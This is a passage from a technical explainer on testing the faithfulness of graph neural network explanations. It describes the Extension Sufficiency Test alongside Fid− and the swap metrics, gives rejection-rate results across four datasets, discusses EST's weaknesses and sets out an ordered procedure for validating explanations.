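| Counterfactual fidelity | the same graph with scrambled gate values | moves | the mask matters |

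Fid− fails to detect the code because the green node alone still gives at least as many red nodes as blue ones (zero of each), so the extractor selects green again. Deleting edges also misses the code, because it can't change the number of nodes. So does the swap as Azzolin, Teso and colleagues implement it, because it takes the other graph from the same class, which also has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. Fid+ and counterfactual fidelity both alter the signal that the classifier reads, so the output changes even though the signal contains none of the evidence. Requiring both sufficiency and necessity doesn't help, since the green node passes both tests.

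The code can fail when we delete only some of the red and blue nodes. If we keep green and violet, there are 32 ways to choose which of the three red and two blue nodes stay. Six of them leave a blue majority: either blue node alone, both blue nodes alone, or both blue nodes with one red node. In those six graphs the network switches to class 1, even though the green node, which supposedly explains class 0, is still there.

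### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues turn this idea into a general test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It considers every graph between the explanation and the full input, and takes the largest change in the output:

$$\mathrm{EST}(S, G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between predictions. In a self-explaining GNN, we have to rerun the extractor on every altered graph. If we reused the old mask, the classifier would receive the same signal each time, and the test would not detect the count that produced that signal.

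Trying every possible graph takes too long, so the test uses a random sample. Each draw keeps the whole explanation, keeps each node outside it with probability 0.5, and then keeps each remaining edge outside it with probability 0.5. With a budget of 50 draws, the test is practically certain to expose the green node in the seven-node graph.

EST also catches some cases of hindsight bias. In the star graph with three black edges and two blue ones, a mask that keeps one black edge passes Fid−. But in five of the 16 ways to add back the other four black and blue edges, black no longer outnumbers blue, so EST would reject the mask.

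Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that, if we could check every graph, a smallest label-preserving subgraph would pass only if the label also stayed the same however much of the rest of the graph we added back. The single nitro group passes, but the single black edge and the green node fail.

### Explanations known to be unfaithful

Researchers had mostly validated faithfulness metrics against expected patterns or gradually randomised explanations. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues instead built a benchmark from explanations that are certainly wrong. The networks are accurate, but their explanations contain only parts that carry no information about the label, such as punctuation in a sentence from a film review or background in an image of a digit. The benchmark covers GSAT, DIR and SMGNN on the four datasets from the label-encoding experiments.

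For a test of sufficiency, the rejection rate is the share of explanations for which at least one alteration changes the prediction:

$$\mathrm{RejRatio} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,S) \in D}\ \max_{G'}\ \mathbb{1}\{f(G) \neq f(G')\}$$

In a test of necessity, an alteration counts against the explanation if the prediction stays the same. A prediction that becomes highly uncertain counts as changed. Each metric uses up to 50 alterations per graph. Since all the explanations are unfaithful, a perfect metric would reject 100% of them.

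Several established metrics rejected almost none of the explanations on some datasets. This happened with the complement swap, the randomised Fid− and counterfactual fidelity on the red-and-blue graphs, with Fid− on the film sentences, and with Fid+ on Mutag. EST rejected about half of the explanations or more in all of these cases.

The underlying scores show the same pattern. The table gives the change in class probabilities, in percentage points, as a range over the three networks. A low value makes the explanation look faithful.

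| Dataset | Fid− | Randomised Fid− | Complement swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV (red and blue nodes) | 7–20 | 0–6 | 0–1 | 46–47 |
| MNIST superpixels | 68–89 | 77–86 | 44–50 | 98–99 |
| Mutag | 13–38 | 43–49 | 31–39 | 90–95 |
| SST2P (film sentences) | 8–26 | 2–8 | 1 | 46–58 |

EST reports the largest change over its draws, while the other sampled metrics usually report the average, which partly explains EST's higher values here. The rejection rates are a fairer comparison because they use the worst case for every metric. Two descriptions of the randomised Fid− may also not match. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues describe removing each edge outside the subgraph with probability 0.9, whereas Zheng and colleagues keep each one with that probability. This doesn't affect the argument for the red-and-blue graphs, because their labels don't depend on edges.

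They also applied three of the metrics to networks trained with their normal losses, the same runs in which some explanations turned out to encode the label. The rejection rates, in percent:

| Dataset | Network | EST | Fid− | Randomised Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV | DIR | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MNIST superpixels | GSAT | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
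| MNIST superpixels | SMGNN | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Mutag | GSAT | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Mutag | SMGNN | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

EST rejected nearly all of the background patches SMGNN selected on the digits and very few of the emotional words SMGNN selected in film sentences, as we would hope. The older metrics varied a lot between training runs. In one run of SMGNN on the red-and-blue graphs, the explanation for class 0 was the green and violet nodes. EST rejected 99% of these explanations and Fid− rejected none. The randomised Fid− rejected 98%, but deleting edges doesn't change the colour counts, so the network was probably reacting to unfamiliar graphs.

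Even here, EST failed to reject about half of the plausible but incomplete explanations for the digits with coloured patches. It rejected 51% of SMGNN's and 54% of GSAT's. Fid− rejected 51% and 45%, and the randomised Fid− rejected 0% and 16%.

### Where EST goes wrong

EST can reject a faithful explanation because the altered graph is unlike the graphs the network was trained on. A draw keeps a bond between two atoms outside the explanation only if it keeps both atoms and the bond itself, which happens one time in eight. Most draws therefore turn a molecule into scattered fragments. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues acknowledge the problem and accept false alarms in order to miss fewer unfaithful explanations. This makes the high rejection rates on Mutag hard to interpret.

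They ran a check on the two datasets where the relevant features are known, using deliberately generous explanations, such as all the red nodes for class 0 or the whole digit with its surroundings. EST rejected only 1% of these on the red-and-blue graphs and 1% to 7% on the digits, while the complement swap rejected 35% to 93%. On the red-and-blue graphs, a swap can bring in more blue nodes than the explanation has red ones, which changes the correct answer. The check is reassuring for EST, but it doesn't cover molecules.

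The search budget is the second weakness. Suppose a larger graph has 60 red nodes and 40 blue ones, again with green as the explanation. A draw that keeps half the nodes has a blue majority 1.8% of the time, so the probability of getting at least one in 50 draws is about 59%. With 70 red and 30 blue, the chance per draw is about 0.0016%, and even 1,000 draws would usually not produce one. This probably helps explain why the rejection rate for GSAT on these graphs kept rising with the budget but reached only about 65%. The other metrics gained little from larger budgets and levelled off at around 17% at best.

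Varying the deletion rate should help more than adding draws. If each draw kept only 2% of the nodes, about 16% of draws from the graph with 70 red and 30 blue nodes would have a blue majority. But such small graphs also differ most from those the network was trained on.

EST can't detect surplus edges. Adding to an explanation leaves fewer graphs to check, and if the explanation is the whole graph, nothing remains to delete. GSAT's rejection rate on the film sentences is exactly zero because its explanation there keeps the entire sentence.

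Even an exhaustive EST tests only sufficiency under deletion. In the star graph, an explanation with all three black edges passes because two blue edges cannot outnumber them. But the network also counted the blue edges, which the explanation leaves out.

### An order for the tests

No single test is enough, but the tests work well in sequence. We check last whether the mask agrees with the expected pattern, so that the result can't influence which mask we accept.

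1. Fix the explanation. Choose a cut-off, turn the scores into a hard subgraph and record its size before testing, then check its stability across seeds and on a second pass. A pass shows only that the procedure gives a repeatable answer.

2. Run the network on the subgraph alone, and on random subgraphs of the same size. If the explanation preserves the label much more often, we can claim that it contains more of what the network needs for this label than an arbitrary choice would. We can't yet claim that the network used it.

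3. Run EST on the complete network, including the extractor if there is one. Use several deletion rates, and raise the budget until the rejection rate stops rising. A pass means that no deletion we tried outside the subgraph changed the label. After a failure, look for the smallest deletion that flips the label. If removing one or two atoms is enough, the explanation has probably left out evidence, whereas a flip after removing half the molecule may come from distribution shift.

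4. Look for surplus by dropping one edge of the explanation at a time and repeating step 3. If the smaller explanation still passes, leave that edge out. Once no edge can go, we can claim that the explanation is sufficient and has no spare parts, within the limits of the search. Single edges are enough to check, because adding edges to an explanation that passes an exhaustive EST can never make it fail.

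5. Remove the explanation from the full graph. If the label changes, and still does so with gentler deletions, a post-hoc explanation has passed a test of necessity, and we can claim that this prediction depended on at least part of it. If the label stays the same, search the remaining graph for a second explanation, such as another nitro group. For a self-explaining GNN a pass adds little, because removing a mere signal changes the output too.

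6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on many graphs, and report how many explanations pass all of them. A high share supports a claim about how the network usually behaves on such data, not just about one prediction. Removing a whole layer's edges, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues did, can then test claims about where in the network the evidence matters.

7. Compare the surviving explanations with the expected pattern. If they agree, we can claim that the network relies on evidence that experts would recognise. If they disagree, the mask has already passed the tests that could have shown it to be wrong, so the disagreement is more likely to be a discovery about the network.
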